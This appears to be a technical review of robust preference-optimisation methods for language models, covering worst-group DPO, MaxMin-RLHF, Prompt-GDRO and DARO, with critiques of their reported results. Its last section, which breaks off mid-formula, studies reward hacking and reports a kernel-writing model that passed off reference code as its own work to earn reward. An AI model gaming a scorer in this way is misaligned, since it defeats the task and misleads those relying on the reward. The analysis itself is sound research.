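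Ramesh and colleagues tested DPO and IPO in simulations with a known true reward, using two groups, eight possible responses, 300 comparisons and 20 random seeds. IPO is a variant of DPO that trains towards a fixed margin of $h = 1/(2\lambda)$ instead of widening the margin without limit. In the main set-up, worst-group training gave the lowest worst-group loss, and its chosen responses lost the least true reward in the worst group. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size did nearly as well. When the groups were equal in size but differed in difficulty, this weighting had no effect, but worst-group training still helped.

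In one variation of the simulation, worst-group IPO reached a lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO but chose worse responses by the true reward. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which did not affect worst-group DPO. This result is the closest their paper comes to a test of reward hacking, because the measure that training minimised improved while true performance declined.

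### The test on five countries

For a test on a real language model, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. The prompt named the country and listed the possible answers, and the model replied with a letter. The preferred response was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected response was another answer picked at random. After supervised fine-tuning of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the popular answers, they trained it with either ordinary IPO or the worst-group version, using five seeds.

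Worst-group training reduced the highest loss among the five countries, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. Ramesh and colleagues present these results as graphs and give no numbers for the worst group or the average, so it is unclear how large the gain was, or whether and by how much the average worsened.

The weights moved towards two countries on which the model was already less accurate before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, both of which had more data than India or China. In that case, giving extra weight to the smallest groups would have helped the wrong countries.

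Ramesh and colleagues tested on only 10 per cent of the data, roughly 30 to 70 questions per country, so a single answer could change a country's accuracy by one to three percentage points. The two methods also used different learning-rate schedules. The worst-group runs started at twice the rate of the ordinary runs and lowered it when the worst group's loss stopped improving, whereas the ordinary runs lowered theirs based on the average loss. Some of the gain may therefore come from tuning the schedule for the worst group rather than from the changing group weights.

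Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that training for the worst group can lower average performance. As a compromise, they propose minimising

$$(1-c)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + c \max_g L_g,$$

where $L_g$ is the DPO loss of group $g$, the fixed weights $\mu_g$ define the average, and $c$ runs from 0 for average training to 1 for worst-group training. With two equally weighted groups and $c = 0.5$, the worse group's weight can never exceed 0.75. They leave the choice of $c$ to future work. They also note that the method has no significant advantage over ordinary training when the groups are similar in size and difficulty.

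### Why a country is not a difficulty level

Each country's survey contains both easy and hard questions, so raising a country's weight also raises the weight of questions that the model already answers correctly. Countries can also disagree about the right answer to the same question, a conflict that does not arise between easy and hard prompts. A policy that was not given the country could satisfy only one side of such a disagreement.

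A high loss may also mean that a group's members disagree with one another. If 60 per cent of a group prefer one response and 40 per cent the other, the lowest possible average loss on that comparison is 0.67, compared with 0.20 if 95 per cent agree. Worst-group training would keep giving extra weight to the divided group even after the policy had learned its preferences perfectly. The five-country test avoided this problem by marking the most popular answer as preferred, however narrow its lead, which also hid minority opinion within each country.

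Reinforcement learning has almost no gradient on a prompt where the policy nearly always fails. DPO does not neglect difficult examples in this way, because its gradient on a comparison is proportional to $\sigma(-\lambda h)$, which is larger when the policy has the order wrong. This factor is 0.88 when the policy's implied reward is 2 higher for the rejected response, and 0.12 when it is 2 higher for the preferred one.

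But a low DPO loss does not mean that the policy can produce a good answer. Suppose training raises the probability of the preferred response from one in a million to one in 100,000 and leaves the rejected response unchanged. Then $h$ rises by 2.3 and the loss falls, but the policy still almost never gives the preferred response, so the prompt would remain hard for reinforcement learning. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that groups could also be subjects such as mathematics and physics, which would be closer to difficulty levels. Their language-model experiment used only countries.

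### MaxMin-RLHF: one reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep the reward model but train a separate one for each group of people. Their expectation–maximisation algorithm infers the groups by alternating between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's reward model. Reinforcement learning then maximises the KL-penalised reward of the worst-off group:

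$$\max_\pi \min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$.

A single reward model learns an average of everyone's preferences. Suppose 80 per cent of people choose response A over response B nine times out of ten, and the other 20 per cent choose it one time in ten. People then choose A 74 per cent of the time, so a single reward model scores A about 1.0 higher than B. The majority's preferences imply a difference of 2.2 in favour of A, and the minority's imply 2.2 in favour of B. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss this averaging causes for a group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population gets smaller.

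Chakraborty and colleagues illustrated this with film reviews, where most simulated annotators preferred positive text and a minority preferred concise text. A policy trained on a single reward model wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness. They report that their method outperformed existing ones in experiments with GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review test with minority shares from 1 to 20 per cent and found that the minority's results got worse as its share shrank, coming close to parity with the majority only at about 20 per cent. Small groups do worse because each reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons. The error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with 5 per cent of the data has a bound about 4.5 times larger than it would with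 all of the data.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore learn shared features from everyone's comparisons and fit only the weights on those features separately for each group. They report win rates up to 20 per cent higher than with MaxMin-RLHF. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a more efficient way to combine preferences, also describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable to train and computationally demanding because it needs several reward models.

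MaxMin-RLHF also brings back the problem of comparing rewards between groups. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that preference comparisons determine each group's reward only up to a constant, so the wrong group could appear worst off. They avoid this by assuming that every reward is a linear function of known features. Worst-group DPO doesn't need this assumption, because its loss depends only on differences between two responses to the same prompt.

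The method could even make reward hacking easier in small groups. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and a small minority may well provide fewer than that. If the minority's reward model gives the lowest scores, the policy trains against that model alone. Chakraborty and colleagues' theory does not cover this problem, because it assumes unlimited data to isolate the effect of disagreement between groups. Their experiments tested how fairly the method serves different groups and were not designed to detect reward hacking.

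### Robustness without named groups

Some methods do without groups and train against the worst distribution within a set distance of the data. One can picture an adversary who changes the training distribution to make the policy's loss as high as possible, within a fixed budget. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q:\, D(Q,P) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the training data, $Q$ is the adversary's distribution, $D$ measures the distance between them and $\rho$ is the budget.

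With named groups, the adversary can put all the weight on one group but must give every example in it the same weight. With a distance limit, the adversary can pick out individual examples but move only a limited amount of weight. The next table shows the size of this difference for a group that makes up 20 per cent of the data and contains all the highest-loss examples. The weights follow from the definitions of the distances.

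| Limit on the adversary | Budget | Largest weight on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Named groups | none | 100% |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 30% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.1 | 33% |
| KL divergence | 0.01 | 26% |

At these budgets, the distance-based methods give such a group less than twice its usual weight. They protect against moderate changes in the data. Unlike methods that use named groups, they cannot guarantee good performance for a small group, but they don't require anyone to decide in advance which groups matter.

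In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) limit the adversary by total variation, the share of the weight it may move. They apply this limit when fitting the reward model and when training the policy, and propose a version for DPO. In each batch, the algorithm finds the most damaging weights within the limit and takes a gradient step with them.

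In a batch of 100 comparisons, a budget of 0.1 moves all the weight from the ten with the lowest losses to the one with the highest, which then counts eleven times as much as usual. This helps if that comparison is unusual but correctly labelled. If an annotator mislabelled it, the reward model learns the mistake more strongly.

During policy training, the adversary gives extra weight to prompts whose responses have the lowest KL-penalised reward. This is close to reweighting by difficulty, but with individual prompts instead of groups. It has the same weakness as other methods that rely on the reward model's scores to find hard prompts.

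For simple linear models, Mandal and colleagues prove that robust reward fitting needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, with batches of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$, to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best result. Robust policy training needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps but batches of about $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes batches sixteen times as large.

Gemma models with 2 billion parameters and Mistral models with 7 billion were trained on the Unified-Feedback dataset, then tested on two unfamiliar datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT Bench. The robust reward models were more accurate on average, with a marked gain on reasoning. Robust policy training and robust DPO also improved results on unfamiliar tasks.

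Mandal and colleagues cite over-optimisation as one reason for their work, but these tests measure performance on new data. A more accurate reward model could still reduce hacking, since Gao and colleagues attribute most over-optimisation to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Testing this would require training a policy against the robust reward model for long enough to see whether true reward falls later, or falls less, than with a standard reward model.

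*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to DPO alone and contrasts it with methods that need named groups. One version limits the adversary by KL divergence, which allows it to reweight the existing comparisons. The other uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data would have to move. This adversary can also alter the comparisons themselves, but larger changes count more towards its limit. For a simple class of policies, the paper proves that the error in the learned parameters shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data.

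Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on preferences generated by a reward model called ArmoRM, then evaluated them on different objectives. Ordinary DPO did worse when the training and evaluation rewards differed, and both robust versions consistently outperformed it. Like Gao and colleagues in their gold-reward experiments, Xu and colleagues judged the policy by a different standard from the one used to train it. But they tested how well it handles a change in what people want, whereas a test of hacking measures whether stronger optimisation of one reward eventually lowers another. They name reward hacking as one of three reasons why alignment is fragile, but concentrate on another, changes in preferences.

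### Reweighting parts of a response

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, reweight parts of a response instead of prompts or groups. They build on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a form of PPO that uses a DPO-trained model to give a reward for every token. They cut each response into at most eight spans, at points where the policy gave the token it chose a probability below 0.05. Spans with a higher average PPO loss then get more weight. The KL version makes the weights grow exponentially with the loss, while the chi-squared version minimises

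$$\text{mean}(L) + \sqrt{\rho}\;\text{sd}(L),$$

where $L$ is the loss of a span and sd is the standard deviation across all the spans in a batch. Like the gap penalty, this discourages uneven results, but across spans instead of groups.

A span can have a high loss without being part of a hard prompt. PPO's loss depends on the advantage, which measures whether the response did better or worse than the critic predicted. If the policy almost always fails on a prompt and the critic has learned to predict this, the advantage is close to zero and so is the loss. The method therefore emphasises spans that did worse than predicted and does little for prompts on which the policy routinely fails.

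Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks. GSM8K covers school arithmetic, and two variants change its prompt format or translate it into Spanish. MATH-500 covers harder mathematics, and GPQA covers graduate-level science. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column is the unweighted average of the other five.

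| Method | GSM8K | New format | Spanish | MATH-500 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 73.2 | 75.2 | 65.6 | 17.0 | 25.8 | 51.4 |
| DPO | 73.9 | 76.4 | 66.4 | 20.1 | 20.7 | 51.5 |
| RTO | 73.2 | 74.4 | 66.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 | 51.6 |
| Robust RTO, KL | 77.3 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 53.5 |
| Robust RTO, chi-squared | 78.7 | 79.5 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 27.3 | 54.9 |

Neither robust version did worse than ordinary RTO on any of these benchmarks. When Jin and colleagues trained and tested on GSM8K itself, the robust versions scored only slightly lower, with 80.1 per cent for the KL version and 79.8 for the chi-squared version, against 80.2 for ordinary RTO. The robust versions took 16 to 17 per cent longer to train. Each result comes from a single training run, and the gain of 4.4 points on MATH-500 amounts to 22 problems.

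Reweighting was less successful with ordinary PPO. It raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.2 per cent to about 77, but lowered it on MATH-500 from 17.0 per cent to 15.8 with the KL version and 14.2 with the chi-squared version. The improvement on harder problems therefore depended on RTO's per-token reward, which standard RLHF does not have.

The coding results, from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, are also less impressive beside those of supervised fine-tuning. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, ordinary RTO scored 60.6 per cent and the robust versions scored 69.0 and 70.2, but supervised fine-tuning alone scored 69.4. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems, the better robust version and supervised fine-tuning both scored 40.5 per cent, compared with 37.8 for ordinary RTO. Most of the gain over RTO on these two benchmarks therefore only brought the robust versions up to the level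 of supervised fine-tuning. On the third benchmark, HumanEval, the KL version scored 2.4 points below RTO and the chi-squared version scored 0.6 points above it.

Jin and colleagues did not measure reward hacking. They scored models on correct answers, a dependable measure of quality, but did not compare accuracy with the learned reward as training proceeded. DPO scored 6.7 points below supervised fine-tuning on HumanEval and 16.4 points below it on LiveCodeBench, which they consider consistent with over-optimisation. Neither the robust versions nor ordinary RTO and PPO had a comparable drop, so the reweighting was not what prevented it.

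## Does extra weight on hard prompts help when answers can be checked?

Mathematics problems test reweighting more cleanly because a program checks the answers, so a low success rate cannot come from a harsh reward model. In the experiments below, models became more accurate when training gave some problems more weight or more rollouts. But most of the extra effort went to problems that the policy could already solve occasionally, and reweighting cannot help with a problem while every attempt at it fails. These studies reward correct answers in training and count them in testing, so they provide evidence about the neglect of hard prompts, not about reward hacking.

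### How Prompt-GDRO sets the weights

Panaganti and colleagues, at Tencent, add group weights to GRPO and call the method Prompt-GDRO. Each training step runs as follows.

1. The policy answers a batch of 256 problems, and a program gives each response a reward of +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not.
2. For each problem, the algorithm records whether at least one of eight responses was correct, and averages this result with those from recent visits to the same problem. The average places the problem in one of ten bins, numbered from 0 (under 10 per cent) to 9 (90 per cent or more). A problem changes bin only when its average crosses the boundary by a set margin, so that chance results do not keep moving it back and forth.
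3. The algorithm calculates the average loss $\bar\ell_b$ in each bin and updates a smoothed score, $S_b \leftarrow 0.88\,S_b + 0.12\,\bar\ell_b$.
4. It limits the score to a fixed range and turns it into a weight, $\omega_b = \min(e^{0.65\,S_b},\, 15)$.
5. It multiplies the advantages of every rollout by the weight of the problem's bin, and GRPO then updates the policy.

The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues compounds the weights at every step, so a lasting gap in loss eventually puts nearly all the weight on the worst group. Here the weight depends only on recent loss, so a gap of 1 between two bins' scores gives the worse bin 1.9 times the weight of the other for as long as the gap lasts.

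Panaganti and colleagues show that exponential weights of this kind correspond to a smooth version of the worst-group loss,

$$R_\eta(\theta) = \frac{1}{\eta} \log \sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b(\theta)},$$

where $L_b$ is the loss in bin $b$, $B$ is the number of bins and $\eta$ is the sharpness, 0.65 in step 4. The gradient of $R_\eta$ is an average of the bins' gradients, weighted in proportion to $e^{\eta L_b}$. As $\eta$ grows, $R_\eta$ approaches the loss of the worst bin, and it never exceeds that loss by more than $(\log B)/\eta$.

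With ten bins and a sharpness of 0.65, that margin is 3.5. If the loss is the negative of the reward, it can only range from −1 to 1, so the guarantee is uninformative at this setting. If one bin has a loss of 1 and the other nine have a loss of 0, the worst bin gets 18 per cent of the weight, compared with 10 per cent under equal weights and 100 per cent under strict worst-group training.

Step 5 moves the method further from group DRO because the weight applies to each problem, so a bin's total influence also depends on how many problems it contains. If a bin holds 1 per cent of the batch and has the maximum weight of 15, while every other bin has a weight of 1, it accounts for only 13 per cent of the total weight. Prompt-GDRO is therefore closer to the distance-limited methods, which shift the data distribution moderately, than to training for the worst group.

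### Results on Qwen3 models

Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3-Base, Alibaba's open model before any fine-tuning, on 14,100 mathematics problems. They tested on five mathematics benchmarks and the science benchmark GPQA. In the table, pass@8 is the percentage of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. The other columns give average accuracy over the eight attempts. The six-benchmark average is an unweighted mean calculated from the published scores. Rollout-GDRO is a companion method that changes the number of rollouts instead of the prompt weights.

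| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME | Six-benchmark average | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | GRPO | 50.62 | 5.42 | 25.8 | 50.74 |
| 1.7B | Prompt-GDRO | 63.20 | 6.88 | 29.7 | 55.68 |
| 1.7B | Rollout-GDRO | 63.98 | 7.50 | 30.0 | 56.14 |
| 4B | GRPO | 72.05 | 11.25 | 38.0 | 56.31 |
| 4B | Prompt-GDRO | 75.78 | 12.92 | 43.6 | 63.70 |
| 4B | Rollout-GDRO | 75.20 | 13.96 | 43.5 | 62.27 |
| 8B | GRPO | 73.45 | 14.38 | 43.6 | 62.04 |
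| 8B | Prompt-GDRO | 76.18 | 16.04 | 46.9 | 67.60 |
| 8B | Rollout-GDRO | 77.88 | 15.63 | 46.1 | 67.75 |

Prompt-GDRO raised pass@8 by 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. The paper's headline gains of 9 to 13 per cent are percentages of GRPO's score. Both methods beat GRPO on every benchmark at every size, although the smallest margin was 0.05 points.

The gains were not consistently larger on harder benchmarks. With Prompt-GDRO, the smallest model improved by 12.6 points on MATH-500 but by only 1.5 points, or about one extra problem in 60, on the much harder AIME competition. The 4-billion-parameter model gained more on olympiad problems (10.5 points) than on MATH-500 (3.7 points).

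A separate small experiment on the MATH dataset directly measured single-attempt accuracy in the worst group. It was 33.92 per cent with GRPO, 37.7 per cent with group DRO on fixed classes and 39.6 per cent with Prompt-GDRO. Fixed-class group DRO soon concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO kept weight on about 24, so the experiment must have divided the problems more finely than the ten difficulty bins. Fixed-class group DRO accounted for two-thirds of Prompt-GDRO's improvement over GRPO, and the remaining 1.9 points could easily be chance. In a group of 150 problems, for example, the standard error of each accuracy figure would be about 4 points.

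The main results come from the best checkpoint of each run. This prevents GRPO from looking worse merely because it trained past its peak, but it also favours the method whose scores vary more, since choosing the highest score tends to select lucky evaluations. The paper does not report the spread across repeated runs, which would show how much this matters.

Panaganti and colleagues describe both methods as compute-neutral, meaning that the average number of rollouts per problem stays at four. Calculating the advantages for the 4-billion-parameter model took 0.043 seconds per step with GRPO, 0.355 with Prompt-GDRO and 0.446 with Rollout-GDRO. Over 1,000 steps, this calculation takes about five minutes longer with Prompt-GDRO than with GRPO, and about seven minutes longer with Rollout-GDRO. The bins could add more computation than this, because they require eight responses per problem and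 training uses only four. The paper does not explain where the other four come from.

### Does the loss measure difficulty?

The weights are supposed to rise with difficulty, but the loss that Panaganti and colleagues define may contain almost no information about difficulty. A rollout's loss is the negative of GRPO's training objective plus a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. GRPO's objective multiplies the rollout's advantage by a ratio, which is the response's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. Until the policy changes, this ratio is 1, and the advantages for a problem always average zero, so the problem's average loss is just the small KL penalty.

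If one of four responses to a problem is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58, so the four sum to zero. If three of the four are correct, the signs are reversed and the sum is again zero. Apart from the KL penalty, the loss is therefore the same for both problems, although the policy solved one three times as often as the other.

The loss changes once the policy has moved, but it still does not rank problems by difficulty. Suppose an update makes correct responses 10 per cent more probable and incorrect ones 10 per cent less. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the loss on a problem with success rate $p$ becomes $-0.2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is −0.1 for a problem solved half the time and zero for a problem that is never or always solved. The algorithm also needs the weights before the update, so only a loss saved from an earlier step could include this effect.

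A footnote in the appendix allows the loss to be the negative of the average reward, which makes more sense for the theory. This loss is 1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds, so a bin of unsolved problems gets 3.7 times the weight of a bin of fully solved ones. But the main text defines the loss using GRPO's objective, which implies quite different weights. Only the code that produced the results can show which definition the experiments used.

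The appendix also states that the algorithm divides the loss by the bin's share of the batch, to stop common bins from dominating. But the average loss in a bin does not grow with the bin's size, so the division favours rare bins. Suppose the loss is the negative reward and the limit on the score has no effect. A bin with half the batch and a loss of 1 then has a score of 2 and a weight of 3.7. A bin with a tenth of the batch and a loss of 0.7 has a score of 7 and reaches the maximum weight of 15. Each problem in the rarer bin gets about four times the weight, even though those problems are easier.

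One reason to want this is that the weights apply to individual problems, so a rare bin would otherwise have little influence. In the example, the two bins have nearly equal total influence, about 1.8 and 1.5. But the extra weight then reflects rarity as much as difficulty, so we cannot tell from the improvement in accuracy which of the two was responsible.

### Which problems received more weight

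Panaganti and colleagues define the bins so that a higher bin means a higher success rate. Later in training, Prompt-GDRO put most of its weight on bins 6 to 8, not on the least-solved problems in bin 0. This is easy to miss because the paper contradicts its own definition, describing the top bins as the hardest in one caption and bin 0 as solved in another.

Bins 6 to 8 still contain problems that the policy usually gets wrong. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in eight is $1-(1-p)^8$, which rises quickly with $p$. The next table converts the bins into single-attempt success rates, assuming that attempts are independent and the success rate is steady.

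| Bin | At least one success in eight | Success rate of one attempt | Sets of four with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 10% | under 1.3% | over 95% |
| 1–5 | 10–60% | 1.3–11% | 63–95% |
| 6–8 | 60–90% | 11–25% | 32–63% |
| 9 | 90% or more | 25% or more | under 32% |

A problem that the policy solves a fifth of the time therefore counts as one of the more solvable ones. With four rollouts, GRPO's expected gradient on such a problem is about two-thirds as large as on one the policy solves half the time. A weight of 1.5 would make up the difference, and more than half the sets of rollouts contain both right and wrong answers to learn from, so extra weight can be most useful on these problems. But every problem in the top bin gets the same weight, whether the policy solves it 25 per cent of the time or every time.

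The bins also lag behind the policy. With batches of 256, each problem comes up about once every 55 steps, so by step 366 the 4-billion-parameter model had trained on each one six or seven times. If the policy failed a problem on the first four visits and solved it on the next three, its average would be 43 per cent, even if the policy could now solve it reliably. The middle bins therefore contain recently learned problems as well as moderately difficult ones.

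Panaganti and colleagues describe the weights as leading the data towards higher bins. Early in training, the average bin number was higher when calculated from the weights than from the problems, and the gap closed as the policy improved. But ten equal, unchanging weights would also produce a closing gap, because their average bin number would stay at 4.5 while the policy's progress moved the problems up from below. For the largest model, most problems ended in bins 8 and 9, and the gap became only slightly negative. Equal weights would have left it far below zero, so that model's weights did move towards higher bins, but they may have followed the data.

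### When every attempt fails

Extra weight makes little difference to the problems in bin 0. At a success rate of 0.02, about 92 per cent of sets of four rollouts contain no correct response. Every advantage in those sets is zero, and stays zero when multiplied by 15.

In the other 8 per cent of sets, the weight increases the update. The expected gradient at a success rate of 0.02 is about a twelfth of the gradient at one half, so a weight of 12 would make the two about equal on average. But the correction would come in rare, large updates, which are noisy and which GRPO's clipping may limit. At a success rate of 0.001, the weight would need to be about 230, far above the cap.

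The sampling settings may have made rare successes even harder to find. During training, Panaganti and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and at each position kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 80 per cent of the probability. A correct solution that depends on an unlikely step could be impossible to sample under these settings.

About 45 per cent of the smallest model's training problems were still in bin 0 at step 605, the last step shown for that model. The largest model's bin 0 was almost empty by step 430. Panaganti and colleagues credit Prompt-GDRO with moving problems out of the lowest bins, but they do not give the same breakdown for GRPO, which would also have solved more problems as training went on.

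More rollouts can produce a learning signal where reweighting cannot. At a success rate of 0.02, using twelve rollouts instead of four raises the chance of at least one success from 8 to 22 per cent. Rollout-GDRO gives each bin between 2 and 12 rollouts per problem. It keeps the average at four by applying a penalty to each rollout, which rises when training uses more than that average and falls when it uses less.

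The theory behind it asks how to divide a fixed number of rollouts so that the gradient is least noisy. If $q_b$ is the share of problems in bin $b$, $v_b$ is the variance of the gradient from a single rollout there, and $n_b$ is the number of rollouts per problem, the aim is to minimise $\sum_b q_b v_b/n_b$ while keeping the average number of rollouts at $\bar n$. The solution is

$$n_b = \bar n\, \frac{\sqrt{v_b}}{\sum_j q_j \sqrt{v_j}}.$$

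For two bins of equal size with variances of 1 and 9 and an average of four rollouts, the best division is two for the first bin and six for the second, which reduces the noise by 20 per cent compared with four each. Panaganti and colleagues estimate from the training logs that Rollout-GDRO reduced a related measure, the average standard error, by 23 to 37 per cent compared with equal rollouts.

This rule gives extra rollouts to the bins with the most varied results, not the worst results. If every observed attempt in a bin fails, its measured variance is zero and it gets the minimum of two rollouts. At a success rate of 0.02, that halves the chance of finding a success, from 8 to 4 per cent. This fits the reported allocations, in which Rollout-GDRO moved rollouts away from bin 0.

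Some of the paper's figures overstate the shift. Panaganti and colleagues write that rare, valuable problems received up to ten times as many rollouts as under equal allocation, but with a maximum of 12 rollouts per problem and an average of 4, the ratio cannot exceed three. They also report that over 80 per cent of the 4-billion-parameter model's budget went to less than 20 per cent of the data. Under the stated limits, a fifth of the problems could use at most 60 per cent of the rollouts. The 80 per cent figure may come from adding up the rollouts per problem in each bin without allowing for the number of problems.

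Rollout-GDRO and Prompt-GDRO produced similar gains by different means. Both moved effort towards problems that the model solved only some of the time, which may be why both worked. Both also use the same binning code, which the GRPO baseline does not, so a run with bins but equal weights and equal rollouts would have been a useful control. The paper includes no such run and describes its ablations as incomplete.

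### Dynamic sampling and DARO

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards sets of rollouts that all pass or all fail and replaces them by generating responses to extra problems. This gives each update more useful examples, but it does not help with problems the policy never solves. It also does not change the balance between hard and easy problems, because the discarded sets contributed no gradient.

The release notes for verl, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning, list a score of 50 on AIME 2024 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained with DAPO. DAPO makes several changes to GRPO besides dynamic sampling, so this score doesn't isolate the effect of dynamic sampling. Zhou and colleagues come closer to isolating it because they used the same clipping and averaging over tokens for DAPO and their GRPO baseline.

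Their own method, DARO, adds weights to dynamic sampling. It groups problems by the number of correct responses among eight rollouts and learns a weight $w_\mu$ for each pass rate $\mu$ by minimising

$$\sum_{\mu \neq 0,1} \big(w_\mu L_\mu - \ln w_\mu\big),$$

where $L_\mu$ is the group's loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_\mu$ to zero gives $w_\mu = 1/L_\mu$. The rule is the opposite of group DRO, because groups with a higher loss get less weight. With losses of 0.2 and 1.0, DARO's ideal weights are 0.83 and 0.17 after rescaling to sum to one, while one step of group DRO from equal weights gives 0.31 and 0.69. Zhou and colleagues want every pass rate to contribute equally to the total loss, so that no level of difficulty dominates training.

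DARO's weights may have stayed far from that ideal. The AdamW optimiser changed them with a learning rate of 0.001, which normally moves a parameter by about 0.001 per update. The runs lasted 300 steps, with two updates per step, so a weight could change by only about 0.6. A weight that started at 1, for a group with a loss of 0.1, would end far short of its target of 10. Small losses would also push all the weights up at nearly the same rate, leaving them almost equal.

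Zhou and colleagues compared DARO with GRPO and three variants on Llama 3.1 and two mathematics versions of Qwen2.5. LIPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so, like Dr. GRPO, it gives problems of medium difficulty relatively more weight than GRPO does. The table shows average accuracy (%) over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
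|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.7 | 39.6 | 49.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | 17.8 | 39.6 | 48.6 |
| LIPO | 16.6 | 39.9 | 49.3 |
| DAPO | 20.3 | 40.1 | 48.4 |
| DARO | 21.4 | 40.6 | 50.8 |

Dynamic sampling alone (DAPO) raised the average score on two models and lowered it on the third, which has 7 billion parameters. DAPO's individual scores on that model average 47.6, not the printed 48.4, so the fall may be larger than reported. DARO had the highest average on all three models, but both it and DAPO generated responses to 384 problems per step, three times the training batch of 128. DARO's gain over GRPO at the same number of steps therefore also reflects extra sampling. DAPO is a fairer baseline, and DARO beat it by 1.1, 0.5 and 2.4 points.

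Dr. GRPO and LIPO give the most weight to prompts that the model solves half the time, and less to those that are easier or harder. This fixed preference brought no consistent benefit, and on Llama it coincided with losses of 0.9 and 2.1 points. Prompt-GDRO had success favouring partly solved problems, but many of those were harder, with a success rate of only 11 to 25 per cent.

DARO's gains also do not show that reweighting helped with the hardest problems. Llama's accuracy on the school arithmetic of GSM8K was 73.0 per cent with DARO, up from 66.3 with GRPO, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. The smaller Qwen model had the same average over the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems with either method, and only the 7-billion-parameter model improved, from 14.8 to 16.1 per cent. Zhou and colleagues had also cut Llama's training set from 45,000 problems to 11,000 easier ones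 because its reasoning was weaker, so its training left out many of the problems it was least able to solve.

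## Can extra weight on hard prompts increase reward hacking?

Extra weight on hard prompts can increase reward hacking if the policy rarely solves them as intended but sometimes finds a response that exploits the scorer. That response may then be the only one to earn a reward, and the extra weight makes training reinforce it faster. Most of the experiments below found more hacking on harder tasks, but none changed the weights on groups of prompts and counted hacks, so the effect of reweighting is inferred from related evidence.

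Extra weight on hard prompts might increase reward hacking, whereas Zheng and colleagues argue that hacking begins on easy data. Both could be true for different rewards. When a reward model has no maximum score, the policy can gain by exploiting it even on answers that are already good. With a pass-or-fail check, the incentive to hack arises on prompts the policy cannot pass any other way.

### When an exploit is the only rewarded response

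Suppose GRPO samples 16 responses to a prompt and only one passes, by exploiting the check. That response has an advantage of 3.9. If eight honest solutions also pass, the exploit's advantage falls to 0.9, and the honest solutions get eight-ninths of the total reinforcement. GRPO therefore reinforces the same exploit more than four times as strongly when no honest solution passes. Extra weight on hard prompts would multiply that larger advantage again.

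*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) describes this happening in training models to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model failed to learn the task and often presented the supplied reference code as a new kernel. The paper suggests that these were probably the only responses with a positive reward, because the model could not write correct kernels, and that GRPO's normalisation then reinforced them disproportionately.

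The scoring rule made the exploit even more rewarding. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference, so reused reference code would score about 1.3, while a genuine kernel that ran at half the reference's speed would score 0.8. Many genuine attempts scored zero because of one small error. Partial credit for code that compiled or ran did not solve the problem, because the model then over-optimised for those intermediate steps.

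Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. Until they added stricter checks, it still hacked on some tasks by rewriting only the trivial operations. They report no hacking rates and did not test the normalisation separately, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

A formula from Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, shows what a weight would do on a single prompt. Let $\pi_h$ be the probability of an honest solution, $\pi_e$ the probability of an exploit that earns the same reward, and $V$ the share of all responses that pass. If the policy learns each prompt separately, the ratio between the two changes at the rate

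$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_h}{\pi_e} = \frac{\omega}{N}\,(\pi_h - \pi_e)(1 - V),$$

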